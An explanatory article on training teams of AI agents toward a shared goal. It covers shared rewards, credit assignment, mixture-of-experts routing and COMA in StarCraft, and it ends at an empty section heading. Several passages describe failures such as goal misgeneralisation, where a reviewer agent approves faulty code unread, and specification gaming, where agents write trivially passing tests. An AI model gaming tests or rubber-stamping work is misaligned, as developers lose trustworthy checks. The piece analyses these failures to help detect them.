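# Training a population of AI systems to pursue a common goal while specialising in different tasks

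## What the question asks and how it can be tested

Developers of AI systems often divide a job among several language models instead of giving all of it to one. In software development, for example, one agent might write the code for a new feature, another test it, and a third review the change before it enters the product. An agent here is a model that acts in steps, choosing each action based on what it has itself seen and done so far. The three agents do different work, but the people who run them want all of it to contribute to working software.

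Developers can set up a team of specialised AI systems with instructions alone, or they can train it. In training, the team attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the models to make high-scoring behaviour more common. The questions are whether training towards one objective can produce members that do different jobs well, and whether the resulting team pursues what its designers meant. These questions are hard to answer partly because people use "common goal" for three claims of increasing strength.

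### Same reward, same end, intended end

The weakest claim is that the members earn the same reward. Suppose the developers keep a set of acceptance tests hidden from the team, run them on the finished feature, and give all three agents a score of 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) call a single joint signal of this kind the team reward in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*. With individual rewards, the developers would instead score the writer for its code and the tester for the bugs it found. We can tell which kind of reward a team received from the training set-up.

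A stronger claim is that the members pursue the same goal. An agent's goal here means whatever its actions tend to bring about across many situations, including ones not seen in training. The strongest claim is that this shared goal is also the one people intended.

Agents trained on the same reward can still learn different goals. Suppose that in training the writer's code was nearly always sound by the time it reached the reviewer, so quick approval usually earned a score of 1. The reviewer may have learned to get changes approved, while the tester learned to find inputs that break the code. Nobody could tell these goals apart on the training tasks, because both led to a working feature. If the writer then handled a request badly, the tester would report a failure and the reviewer would approve the change anyway. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes how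 a single system can competently pursue an undesired goal even when its designers specified the right one. The best-known small example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), where an agent trained on game levels with a coin always at the far end could still cross levels skilfully but ignored the coin once the experimenters moved it. In a team, this can happen separately in each member, since each sees a different part of the work.

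Agents can also share a goal that is not the intended one. Suppose the reward is changed so that the team scores 1 whenever the tester's own tests pass. All three agents can now settle on getting those tests to pass, with the tester writing tests that almost any code would satisfy, the writer doing the minimum, and the reviewer approving the result. They cooperate perfectly but produce poor software. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that rewarding a tester simply for tests that correct code passes gives it an incentive to write trivial or overly permissive ones. Shah and colleagues call this kind of failure specification gaming. A better reward would fix the permissive tester, whereas the careless reviewer already had a good reward and needed more varied training.

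Members can also advance one another's goals without sharing a reward, provided that the helper benefits too. Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s3*, found that individually rewarded agents cooperated on a task where each gained from the others' reports, but stopped sharing reports on a task where doing so helped only their teammates.

### Where the specialisation can sit

The writer, tester and reviewer could differ in several ways, and the word "population" fits some of them better than others.

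At one extreme, the specialists are parts of a single network, each active for only some inputs. They divide labour, but no part has its own history or takes its own actions, so they are not a team of agents. At the other extreme, called weight-level specialisation, each agent has its own weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) set up their problem this way in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, with a separate policy for every agent. A policy is the rule, here a trained network, that turns an agent's history into its next action. In one experiment they paired models of different sizes from different developers.

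Context-level specialisation lies between the two: the members run on identical weights and differ only in their instructions, tools and histories. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies a pair of agents that share one set of weights but have different system prompts, the standing instructions at the start of a model's input. Sunehag and colleagues had done much the same with small game-playing networks. They fed a role label into a shared network, so two members with the same label and history would behave identically.

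AI systems form a population in the full sense only if they have separate weights, so that further training can make them more different from each other. Context-level specialisation produces several agents that share one trained system. These agents still count as a team, since each sees different things and acts on its own, and they need much less storage and compute than separate systems. But any training meant to improve the reviewer also changes the writer, and all three agents share any blind spot in the weights. The reviewer may well miss the same bugs that the writer tends to make.

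### The formal model

The standard mathematical description of a team with one objective is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, define it and work out how hard it is to solve. For the software team its parts are these:

| Symbol | Meaning | In the software team |
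|---|---|---|
| *I* | the agents, numbered 1 to *n* | writer, tester, reviewer |
| *S* | the possible states of the world | the code, the unread messages, the remaining time |
| *A*ᵢ | the actions open to agent *i* | text it can produce, including messages and commands |
| *P*(*s*′ \| *s*, **a**) | the chance of reaching state *s*′ after the joint action **a** | how edits and commands change the code |
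| Ωᵢ and *O* | what agent *i* can observe, and how likely each observation is | the tester sees test output, the reviewer sees the change |
| *R*(*s*, **a**) | one reward for the whole team | 1 if the hidden tests pass, otherwise 0 |
| *T* | the number of steps | the limit on the length of the attempt |

A joint action **a** = (*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ) consists of one action from each agent. Each agent *i* chooses its action *a*ᵢ using only its private history *h*ᵢ, according to its policy πᵢ(*a*ᵢ | *h*ᵢ). Solving the problem means finding the set of policies with the highest expected total reward.

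Bernstein and colleagues proved that this is intractable in general. For two or more agents and a fixed number of steps (smaller than the number of states), the problem is complete for the class nondeterministic exponential time. No algorithm can solve every case in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, and any exact method most likely needs doubly exponential time in the worst case. For a single agent with a partial view, exact methods take exponential time. Without a fixed limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can solve every case.

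The proof turns a tiling puzzle into a task for two agents. The environment picks two squares on an enormous grid and shows each agent one of them. Each agent then names a tile for its square, and the team loses a point if the two tiles could not both belong to one valid tiling of the grid. The agents can be sure of never losing a point only if a valid tiling exists and both of them follow it, so finding the best policies is at least as hard as solving the tiling puzzle, which mathematicians already knew to be extremely hard. If both agents could see both squares, the task would be an ordinary single-agent problem. It is harder because each agent sees only its own square, so its choice has to fit everything the other might have seen.

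This is a worst-case result about perfect solutions, so it leaves open how well trained teams do on ordinary tasks. It does mean that researchers can't expect to calculate the best possible team and compare a trained one with it. The model is also limited to a fixed list of agents. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, extends it to teams in which an orchestrator, the agent that divides up and assigns the task, creates new agents during the work.

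### How training rewards a team

Most training of language-model agents uses a policy gradient. The model attempts a task, the attempt gets a score, and the algorithm nudges the weights θ in the direction

*A* · ∇θ log πθ(*a* | *h*).

The gradient term is the change in the weights that would make action *a* more likely after history *h*. The factor *A*, the advantage, measures how much better the attempt scored than comparable attempts. Training makes the action more likely when *A* is positive and less likely when it is negative.

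To get *A*, something has to supply the comparison. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training a model for mathematics, introduced the group-relative method: let the model attempt the same problem several times and compare the attempts with one another. The advantage of an attempt with reward *R* is then

*A* = (*R* − mean) / standard deviation,

with both statistics taken over the group. Every token of the attempt (a word or piece of a word) receives the same *A*. The full method also limits how far one update can move the policy. It needs no second network to estimate how good a situation is, which saves memory, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as fast becoming the standard for training agents.

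Jha and colleagues apply the formula to whole teams, so every token each member generates gets the team's advantage. Suppose the software team attempts one feature four times and scores 1, 0, 0, 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5.

| Attempt | What the reviewer did | Team reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | approved the change without reading it | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | found a real fault, which the writer left in | 0 | −1 |
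| 3 | approved the change without reading it | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | found a real fault, which the writer fixed | 1 | +1 |

In the first attempt the reviewer did nothing useful, but training reinforces every word it wrote as strongly as the writer's. In the second the reviewer did its job, but training discourages what it did. Over the four attempts, careful reviewing earned both +1 and −1, and so did approving without checking, so the attempts provide no information about how to review.

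Working out which member's actions caused the joint result is the credit assignment problem. More data helps, but slowly, because behaviour that raises the success rate will turn up more often in winning attempts. If careful review lifts success from 50% to 60%, it takes about fifty attempts with review and fifty without before the difference is as large as its standard error. Zhang expects the difficulty to grow with the length of the attempt, because one final score is then divided among more decisions.

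If all four attempts at a task succeed, or all fail, every advantage is zero and the team learns nothing from the task. If only one succeeds, its tokens get an advantage of about +1.73 and the tokens of the failed attempts get about −0.58. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a bias in this method, which is that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to problems that the model nearly always or nearly never solves. So if the team succeeds by luck on a hard feature while the reviewer does nothing, the reviewer's idleness is reinforced especially strongly.

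Poor credit assignment can do lasting damage to a division of labour. Sunehag and colleagues describe a two-player football team whose reward is the number of goals it scores. The team does worse on average when the weaker player shoots, so that player learns to stop shooting and never improves. They call this the "lazy agent" problem, and Zhang, Li and colleagues report a version of it in their pair of language-model agents. One of several remedies long used in game-playing teams is to score each member by the team's result minus the result the team would have had without that member.

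### What a convincing yes would need

Giving three agents different job titles doesn't guarantee that they divide the labour, so the first requirement is a way to measure whether they do. *Emergent Specialization in Populations of Self-Supervised Collaborative Vision Experts* (2026) provides two measures that also apply to the software team. Let *e* be the agent that handles a piece of work and *y* the kind of work it is. Normalised mutual information between *e* and *y* runs from 0, when knowing the kind of work gives no information about who does it, to 1, when the dependence is as strong as it can be. This score can be high even when one agent does nearly all the work. If the writer handles 98 jobs in 100, and the tester and the reviewer each handle one job of a rare kind that no other agent handles, the score is 1. Utilisation, which is the entropy of *e* divided by its maximum, measures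 how evenly the work is spread. In this example it is about 0.10.

Where actions are easy to count, as with calls to particular tools, a researcher can instead directly compare what the agents do. *Predicting Multi-Agent Specialization via Task Parallelizability* (2025) uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which reaches 1 when no two agents ever take the same action. But an agent can act very differently from the others without being useful, as a reviewer that only ever types "approved" does. Zhang, Li and colleagues test for influence by blocking the model's access to one agent's turn and measuring how much the next turn changes. The simplest check of usefulness is to remove the reviewer and see whether the success rate falls.

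The team must also beat what the same resources would buy without teamwork. Suppose one agent delivers a working feature 30% of the time and the team of three 60%. That looks like a doubling. But three agents working separately, each with success rate *p* = 0.3, will produce at least one working feature with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ = 1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%.

This control, best-of-*N*, has *N* agents try the task separately and counts the best answer. It is the main baseline a team of *N* has to beat. Researchers should run it instead of calculating it from an agent's average success rate. Suppose an agent can't build half the features and builds each of the others 60% of the time. Its average is 30%, which would imply about 66% for best-of-three if all the features were equally hard, but the correct figure is about 47%. Best-of-*N* also requires a way to recognise the best answer. Hidden tests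 can do this for software, and where no such check exists, researchers usually use a majority vote instead.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's audit of nine studies (*PACE*, 2026) shows how much the choice of control can matter. In results that Choi and colleagues published in 2025, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time on average and a debate among five agents was right 71.5% of the time, so debate appeared to help. But a majority vote over the five agents' opening answers, taken before any debate, was right 74.7% of the time. Across the nine studies, a team beat a single quick answer in 123 comparisons, but 53 of those leads disappeared when the control sampled several answers.

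The number of agents can understate how many tokens a team uses, because its members also read one another's messages. Three agents that talk for two rounds, with messages as long as their prompts, use as many tokens as nine separate attempts under Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's formula, so best-of-three would be too weak a control. *PACE* also tracks reasoning tokens, money, time, the number of independent attempts and the use of outside tools. Since no comparison can equalise all of these at once, it gives a rule for interpreting unequal comparisons. A control that uses no more resources than the team and does at least as well rules out a gain from teamwork. To support a gain, the team has to beat a control that used at least as much. Trained teams also need a control matched on training, since a team that practised on four times as many attempts may be ahead because of the extra practice.

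The remaining control is a single agent given the whole budget. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared a single agent with five kinds of untrained team on questions that require chaining several facts, giving each the same limit on reasoning tokens. At every limit high enough for useful reasoning, the single agent was the best or statistically tied with the best. At 500 tokens, it averaged 39.0% and the strongest team design averaged 38.0%. The paper's theoretical argument does not depend on the models tested, which date from 2025. If *C* is everything the single agent can read, *Y* is the right answer, and *M* is the messages that team members write from *C*, then *M* cannot contain more information about *Y* than *C* does: I(*Y*; *C*) ≥ I(*Y*; *M*).

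The inequality assumes that an agent makes full use of what it reads. Real models lose track of long or cluttered inputs, and Tran and Kiela expect teams to become competitive on such inputs. The inequality also assumes that one agent could read everything, which is false when team members hold information they cannot simply pool in advance. Software teams seldom have this problem, because their developers could give one agent the code, the test runner and the review guidelines.

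Even a team that beats every control may not be pursuing the common goal. High scores on familiar tasks cannot settle this, because on those tasks "get the tests to pass" and "make the software work" call for the same behaviour. Testing this requires tasks on which the two goals call for different behaviour. An experimenter could plant a wrong test in the project and see whether the team changes the code to satisfy it or reports the test as faulty, or could replace the writer with a worse one and see whether the reviewer still approves.

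*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes a policy that becomes incompetent in a new situation from one that competently advances the wrong goal. To tell which kind of failure occurred in such a trial, researchers can show the reviewer the bad change by itself and ask it to find the fault. If it cannot, it lacks the skill. If it finds the fault at once, yet approved the same change as a member of the team, more skill at reviewing would not have helped.

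## Mixture-of-experts: specialists inside one network

The oldest way to train specialists towards one objective is to put them all inside a single neural network. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small component called the router sends each piece of the input to a few of many subnetworks, called experts, while the rest stay idle. *MoE Routing Testbed* (Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues, 2026) lists Gemini, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 among the large language models built this way. Experts aren't agents, but with them, as with any team, a shared objective may not be enough to make the members divide the work. This problem is easier to study in experts than in a team of agents because researchers can record every routing decision.

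### How the layer works

A language model represents each token, at every layer, by a list of numbers, the vector *x*. In an ordinary model the layer passes *x* through one feed-forward network, a block of weights that transforms it. A mixture-of-experts layer has *N* such networks, *E*₁ to *E*ₙ, with the same shape but different weights. Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, set out the steps:

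1. The router multiplies *x* by its own weights to get a score *h*ᵢ for each expert.
2. It turns the scores into probabilities: *p*ᵢ = exp(*h*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*h*ⱼ).
3. The model runs only the *k* experts with the highest probabilities.
4. It weights their outputs by those probabilities and adds them up: *y* = Σ *p*ᵢ *E*ᵢ(*x*), summed over the chosen experts.

Suppose a layer has four experts and the router gives them scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 for a token. The probabilities are then about 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. With *k* = 2, the layer's output is 0.64 *E*₁(*x*) + 0.24 *E*₂(*x*), and the other two experts are not run. The next token may go to a different pair.

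Nobody tells the router which expert should handle which token. The router and the experts all learn from one loss *L*, which measures how badly the whole model predicts text. Every step from the experts' outputs to the prediction is differentiable, so the training algorithm can calculate how much each running expert matters:

∂*L*/∂*p*ᵢ = ∇*y* *L* · *E*ᵢ(*x*).

This is the change in the loss from using slightly more of expert *i*'s output. If using more would lower the loss, training raises the expert's score for similar tokens. Training also corrects the expert's own weights, but idle experts learn nothing from the token. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, therefore thought that at least two experts had to run each time so that the router could compare them. Fedus and colleagues later found that one was enough.

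The idea dates to 1991, when Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, trained several small networks on a vowel recognition task. Their procedure split the task into parts that very simple networks could solve. In *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*, Nowlan and Hinton compared that system with a single network on vowel recognition. In these early systems, the experts made up the whole model. Shazeer and colleagues made the mixture one layer of a larger language model, which selected experts separately for each word, and reached 137 billion parameters. Fedus and colleagues reached a trillion parameters.

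Mixture-of-experts models are attractive because they can store much more without computing much more. Shazeer and colleagues compared models that did roughly the same amount of computation per word. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better.

| Model | Parameters (millions, without the word tables) | Operations per word (millions) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wide network | 8.4 | 8.4 | 46.1 |
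| 4 experts, all running | 8.4 | 8.4 | 45.0 |
| 32 experts, 4 running | 37.8 | 8.4 | 39.7 |
| 256 experts, 4 running | 272.9 | 8.6 | 35.7 |
| 4,096 experts, 4 running | 4,303.4 | 8.9 | 34.1 |

So the mixture clearly beats a single network when both use the same amount of computation. The models differ in memory, though, since the largest stores about 500 times as many parameters as the first. The result also doesn't show how the experts divide the work. The extra parameters could improve a model even if the division of labour made no sense to a person.

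### Why routing collapses, and what balancing does

Without correction, the router tends to send nearly everything to the same few experts. Shazeer and colleagues attribute this to a feedback loop. The router favours experts that start out slightly better by chance, so they get more training and improve, and the router then favours them even more. The other experts fall behind for lack of practice, as the "lazy agent" did in the previous section's football team.

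They measured the effect of uneven use in a model with 256 experts. When nothing was done to prevent it, the busiest expert received 17.8 times the average load and the model's perplexity was 39.8. With two extra losses that penalised uneven use, the busiest expert received 1.14 times the average and perplexity fell to 35.6. The unbalanced model was no better than the balanced one with 32 experts in the table above, so it had wasted most of its capacity.

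Fedus and colleagues simplified the remedy to a single balancing loss, which they add to the main one:

balancing loss = α · *N* · Σᵢ *f*ᵢ *P*ᵢ.

Here *f*ᵢ is the fraction of tokens that go to expert *i*, *P*ᵢ is the average probability that the router gives to expert *i*, and α sets the strength. For four experts, leaving out α, the two extremes look like this:

| Use of the experts | *f* | *P* | *N* · Σ *f*ᵢ *P*ᵢ |
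|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 4 × 0.25 = 1 |
| One expert takes nearly everything | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 4 × 0.97 ≈ 3.9 |

The fractions *f*ᵢ come from counting, so they have no gradient, and training can lower the loss only through the probabilities *P*ᵢ. The gradient with respect to *P*ᵢ is α*N*·*f*ᵢ, so the more tokens an expert receives, the harder training pushes its probability down. Fedus and colleagues used α = 0.01, which was large enough to balance the load without interfering with the main objective.

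This formula doesn't depend on what the tokens are. With four experts and equal amounts of code, poetry, chemistry and law, a router that gave each subject its own expert would score 1, and so would a router that chose at random. *Taming Sparsely Activated Transformer with Stochastic Experts* (2021) found that adding the balancing loss cut the imbalance between experts from around 10% to under 0.4%, but the router's average confidence in its choices stayed at about 0.55 to 0.60. The paper concludes that routing was still effectively random. Of the two measures in the previous section, balancing raises utilisation but does not by itself raise the mutual information between the expert and the kind of work.

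The balancing loss can even reduce specialisation. Falke and colleagues trained small models on Wikipedia articles in eight languages, chosen for their different scripts. Each model had 32 experts, four of which ran for each token, so a perfect division would give every language four experts of its own. They measured specialisation by finding the largest share of each expert's tokens that came from one language, then averaging those shares over the experts. When they applied the balancing loss to each stretch of text separately, the more evenly the experts were used, the less they specialised. This is because a stretch of Thai can use all 32 experts equally only if 28 of them process text that would otherwise go to the four Thai experts.

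The conflict eased when they balanced over up to 64 stretches of text at once, because a batch containing all eight languages can use every expert even when each expert handles mostly one language. Across 98 configurations, the amount of text balanced over mattered much more than the balancing method. One method needs no extra loss and instead adds an adjustable bias to each expert's score, lowering the bias for overused experts and raising it for underused ones. Falke and colleagues found this about as good as the balancing loss when both balanced over the same amount of text. They also trained models with 9.6 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens. The models all used their experts equally evenly, but those balanced over more text predicted better, with the largest gains on specialised material such as mathematics.

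Hardware limits can have a similar effect to narrow balancing. Many systems cap the number of tokens an expert can take from one batch, and tokens over the cap skip the layer. If 1,600 tokens arrive at four experts and the cap is 1.25 times an even share, each expert can take 500. If the router then sends 900 code tokens to one expert, 400 of them skip the layer. In experiments by Falke and colleagues, tight caps prevented specialisation and cancelled its benefits.

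They also tested a hand-designed division of labour. A fixed rule sent the half of the tokens most typical of one language to that language's experts, and the router placed the rest. This beat every learned router they tried. Applying the rule to every token did worst of all, since digits, punctuation and names belong to no particular language. Some models handle such common material with shared experts, which run for every token, so that the routed experts don't each have to learn it.

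### What the experts specialise in

Mixtral's developers reported in 2024 that they saw no obvious pattern in which topics went to which of the eight experts in each layer of their early open model. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, quote this finding as typical of the difficulty of identifying what experts specialise in. Work on OLMoE, released later that year with 64 experts per layer, suggested instead that experts tend to specialise in broad subject areas. Three much more detailed studies from 2026 also seem, at first sight, to disagree with one another.

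In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) argue that experts are specialists in narrow tasks. For each of several hundred experts in three models, they collected the 20 passages in which the expert's output changed the model's internal state most. A language model then wrote a one-sentence description of the expert's job. To check the description, a second language model used it to tell ten of the expert's strongest passages from ten that belonged to other experts. Most descriptions scored above 0.8 on F1, a measure that combines false alarms and misses, with a maximum of 1. One expert closes brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX, another completes chemical suffixes such as "-amine", and a third continues rules from role-playing games.

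As a further test, they used the descriptions to write new sentences in which a given expert should promote a particular word. The expert was usually among the eight largest contributors to that word in its layer. On sentences written for other experts, it was inactive in 80% of cases. OLMoE, the model tested, runs eight experts per token, so ranking in the top eight shows little more than that the router chose the expert and its output didn't count against the word. The test is good evidence that the descriptions predict routing, but weaker evidence of what the experts contribute.

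They also sorted the vocabulary into clusters and used the Jensen-Shannon divergence to measure how far the words promoted by each expert departed from the average for its layer. In late layers the divergence was much larger with 5,000 narrow clusters than with 10 broad ones, which they take as a sign that experts specialise in narrow tasks instead of broad subjects. Part of that gap is automatic, however, because splitting a cluster in two can never lower the divergence.

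Lasy and colleagues reach a different conclusion: a typical expert has many unrelated jobs. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal state down into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept. For each expert they picked the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it, and then grouped the features by meaning into about 50 clusters. If an expert covered one subject, its 20 features should fall into a single cluster. If features landed in clusters at random, they would fall into

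50 × (1 − (49/50)²⁰) ≈ 16.6

clusters on average. The actual averages were 10.8 in OLMoE and 11.3 in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Experts are therefore more coherent than chance but a long way from having one subject. One of them responds to instructions for the C and C++ compiler and also to herbs and spices.

Lasy and colleagues offer two explanations. Unrelated topics seldom occur together, so they can share an expert's weights with little interference. Balancing may also scatter related text, because if a batch covers only a few subjects and the loss penalises uneven use of the experts, the router has to send tokens on the same subject to different experts. They did not test the second explanation by training models with different batches, but Falke and colleagues' results on the scope of balancing fit it well.

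The two studies disagree more about what counts as an expert's job than about the facts. Herbst and colleagues looked at the moments when an expert had its strongest effect, whereas Lasy and colleagues looked at everything the router sent to it. An expert can have one distinctive task when its effect is strongest and dozens of lesser ones at other times. The scores also have different baselines. With equal numbers of positive and negative passages, a judge that always answers "yes" gets an F1 of 0.67, so 0.8 is less impressive than it looks. Lasy and colleagues made only 15% of their passages positive, which lowers the score for always answering "yes" to 0.26. On this harder test, their descriptions scored 0.49 and 0.60 in the two models.

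When they applied the method of Herbst and colleagues to the same ordinary text, it scored 0.38 and 0.31, and in OLMoE 19% of its descriptions scored zero because they were too narrow. These results contradict the claim that a short label can sum up an expert, but not the claim that experts do distinctive work.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, suggest that specialisation should be studied in individual neurons rather than whole experts. They ranked the neurons inside the experts of six models by how much each contributed on chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese text and code, and kept the top 6.25% for each kind of text. Two samples of the same kind shared 58–74% of these neurons, while samples of different kinds shared 15–24%, compared with about 6% expected from random selection. Neurons therefore do specialise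 by kind of text, but those that specialise in the same kind are spread across different experts.

Their data also explain why earlier researchers could either find subject preferences or miss them. For each subject, between 13% and 23% of the experts held 66–83% of the neurons specific to it, and the router favoured those experts on that subject. But the same experts also held neurons specific to other subjects. Between successive saved versions of OLMoE during its main training, the importance ranking of the experts hardly changed (a median correlation of 0.99), but the ranking of the neurons inside them changed more (0.94), which an analysis of experts alone would have missed.

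Zhou and colleagues also tested usefulness by deleting half the expert neurons from a Qwen3 model, and found that the skills it retained depended largely on which neurons they kept. When they used eleven kinds of text to choose which neurons to keep, the model solved only 4% of a set of short programming problems. When they used only the five kinds that involve writing out an answer, it solved 66.8% and still kept 80% of its original performance on multiple-choice questions.

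Experts' specialisms also depend on the kind of input. Marsili, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation*, studied models that process both images and text. Many experts handled mostly images or mostly text. Inside the models, pieces of images grouped by subject, such as medical scans or satellite pictures, whereas words grouped more by part of speech. Mixtral's developers looked for specialisation by topic in text, where this study suggests the pattern would be weakest.

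### Experts trained apart and joined later

In all the models so far, the experts were trained together, and any division of labour emerged from that training. Developers can also decide the division in advance by training the experts on different data. The result is closer to a population in the sense of the previous section, since the members have separate weights and separate training histories.

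Branch-Train-MiX, which researchers at Meta proposed in 2024, starts by copying one language model several times. Each copy trains separately on its own material, such as mathematics or code. The researchers then place the copies' feed-forward networks side by side as the experts of one model, average the remaining weights, and train the result a little longer so that a router learns to choose among the experts. They reported a better trade-off between accuracy and training compute than the alternatives they tried.

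FlexOlmo, released by the Allen Institute for AI in 2025, drops the final joint training. Each owner of a private data set trains an expert alongside a frozen copy of the same public model. Because every expert is trained to work with the same frozen model, the developers can combine experts that have never trained together, and an owner can later withdraw one. The combined model did better than the public model alone and models merged by earlier methods.

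Both methods use the training data to divide the labour, but they supply the common objective differently. Branch-Train-MiX eventually trains the joined model on one loss, while FlexOlmo never trains the experts on a loss from their joint output. FlexOlmo's experts fit together because each learned the same task, predicting text, alongside the same partner. That works when their contributions can be added together, but it would be much less likely to work for a writer and a tester that have to react to each other.

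Marsili and colleagues tried something in between, giving extra training to specialists that had already emerged. They translated each expert's router weights into the ten words that fit them best. For each subject, such as medicine, they trained only the experts with at least nine words related to it and froze the feed-forward weights of the other experts. This method updated 22–47% of the model's parameters, matched or beat training all of them, and ran four times as fast on average.

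### How far the comparison with agents goes

An expert receives one vector for one token and returns another. It sends no messages, and any information it gets about the rest of the text comes from parts of the network that all the experts share. In the formal model of the previous section, the whole mixture is a single agent with a single policy. The difficulty that Bernstein and colleagues proved does not arise here, because it comes from members having separate views.

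Credit assignment is also far easier in a mixture than in a team of language-model agents. For every token, training can calculate how a small change in each running expert's output would affect the loss. This calculation isn't possible for the team, because the writer's message affects the result through the tester's choice of words and a test run, which have no gradient. The success of mixtures is therefore weak evidence that a shared reward can train a team of agents to divide its work.

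Experts also do not have separate aims that could diverge, because none has its own score to improve at the others' expense. If training produces the wrong goal, the whole model has that goal. Particular behaviours can still depend on a few experts, even though one loss trains the entire network. Lasy and colleagues cite work by Fayyaz and colleagues, who could reliably switch a model's refusals of harmful requests on and off by disabling a small set of experts.

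The feedback loop behind collapse does carry over to a population of agents. A coordinator that learns which agents to call will tend to call whichever is already best, and if the agents are learning too, only that one improves. Giving each agent an equal share of every job would repeat the mistake of balancing over a single stretch of text, because a pure coding job may have nothing for a translator to do. The lesson from Falke and colleagues is to balance over a wide mix of tasks, so that every agent gets enough practice without taking part in every job.

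## StarCraft II and Dota 2: sharing credit and dividing objectives

Between about 2017 and 2022, researchers developed many of the methods for training a team on one reward, mostly using video games. They didn't have the gradient that assigns credit in a mixture of experts, so they needed other ways to turn a team's result into a learning signal for each member. StarCraft and its sequel StarCraft II are war games in which a player commands many units. In Dota 2, two teams of five players fight each other, and each player controls one character, called a hero.

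### Crediting one unit in a battle

In *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2017), Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues put a separate agent in charge of each unit in small StarCraft battles. Each agent could see only as far as its unit's weapons reached. All the agents received the same reward, which was the damage they inflicted minus half the damage they took, plus 10 points for each kill and more than 200 for a win.

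Their method builds on the remedy of scoring each member against what the team would have achieved without it, known as the difference reward. Some default action *c*ᵢ stands in for the absence of agent *i*:

*D*ᵢ = *R*(*s*, **a**) − *R*(*s*, (**a**₋ᵢ, *c*ᵢ)).

Here **a**₋ᵢ stands for everyone else's actions, which stay the same. To calculate this, researchers have to replay the moment with one action changed, which StarCraft doesn't allow, and they have to choose the default. The method of Foerster and colleagues, COMA, avoids both problems by training a second network, the critic, to estimate *Q*(*s*, **a**), the total reward to expect after joint action **a** in state *s*. The critic takes in the whole battlefield and every agent's action, but it is needed only during training. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes COMA as computing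 the difference reward from a learned critic instead of a model of the environment. Each agent's advantage is

*A*ᵢ = *Q*(*s*, **a**) − Σ πᵢ(*a*′ᵢ | *h*ᵢ) *Q*(*s*, (**a**₋ᵢ, *a*′ᵢ)),

summed over the actions *a*′ᵢ open to agent *i*. The sum, called the counterfactual baseline, is the average result of everything the agent might have done, weighted by how likely it was to do each.

Suppose two marines face an enemy, and each either fires or idles with equal probability. The critic has learned these values:

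| | Marine 2 fires | Marine 2 idles |
|---|---|---|
| Marine 1 fires | 10 | 4 |
| Marine 1 idles | 6 | 0 |

The average of the four values is 5. In one battle marine 1 idles, marine 2 fires, and the team scores 6. That is 1 above average, so training on the team reward makes marine 1 more likely to idle. COMA instead holds marine 2's shot fixed. Marine 1's average result would then have been (10 + 6) / 2 = 8, so its advantage is 6 − 8 = −2, and training discourages the idling. The four possible battles compare as follows:

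| Marine 1 | Marine 2 | Team reward | Advantage of both, from the team reward | COMA, marine 1 | COMA, marine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fires | fires | 10 | +5 | +2 | +3 |
| fires | idles | 4 | −1 | +2 | −3 |
| idles | fires | 6 | +1 | −2 | +3 |
| idles | idles | 0 | −5 | −2 | −3 |

The team reward is misleading in single battles but right on average. When marine 1 fires, its advantage from the team reward averages (5 − 1) / 2 = +2, which is what COMA gives it every time. Foerster and colleagues proved that, in general, subtracting the counterfactual baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged. COMA therefore keeps the team's training objective the same and, as long as the critic's estimates are good, removes noise caused by the teammates' choices. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) argues that the original critic was incorrect because it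 used the true state instead of the histories the agents act on.

Foerster and colleagues trained each method 35 times. The table gives average win rates as percentages. The "ordinary baseline" is the same kind of critic without the counterfactual. The "independent" column shows the better of two methods in which each agent's critic saw only that agent's view.

| Battle (equal sides) | COMA | Ordinary baseline | Independent | Hand-written rule |
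|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 87 | 83 | 56 | 35 |
| 5 marines | 81 | 71 | 63 | 66 |
| 5 wraiths | 82 | 76 | 57 | 70 |
| 2 dragoons, 3 zealots | 47 | 39 | 27 | 63 |

The counterfactual added 4 to 10 points, but better credit assignment was not enough to produce good specialists. In the last battle, the only one with different kinds of unit, a simple rule (run into range, then attack one enemy at a time) beat every trained team on average.

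### Combining the members' values

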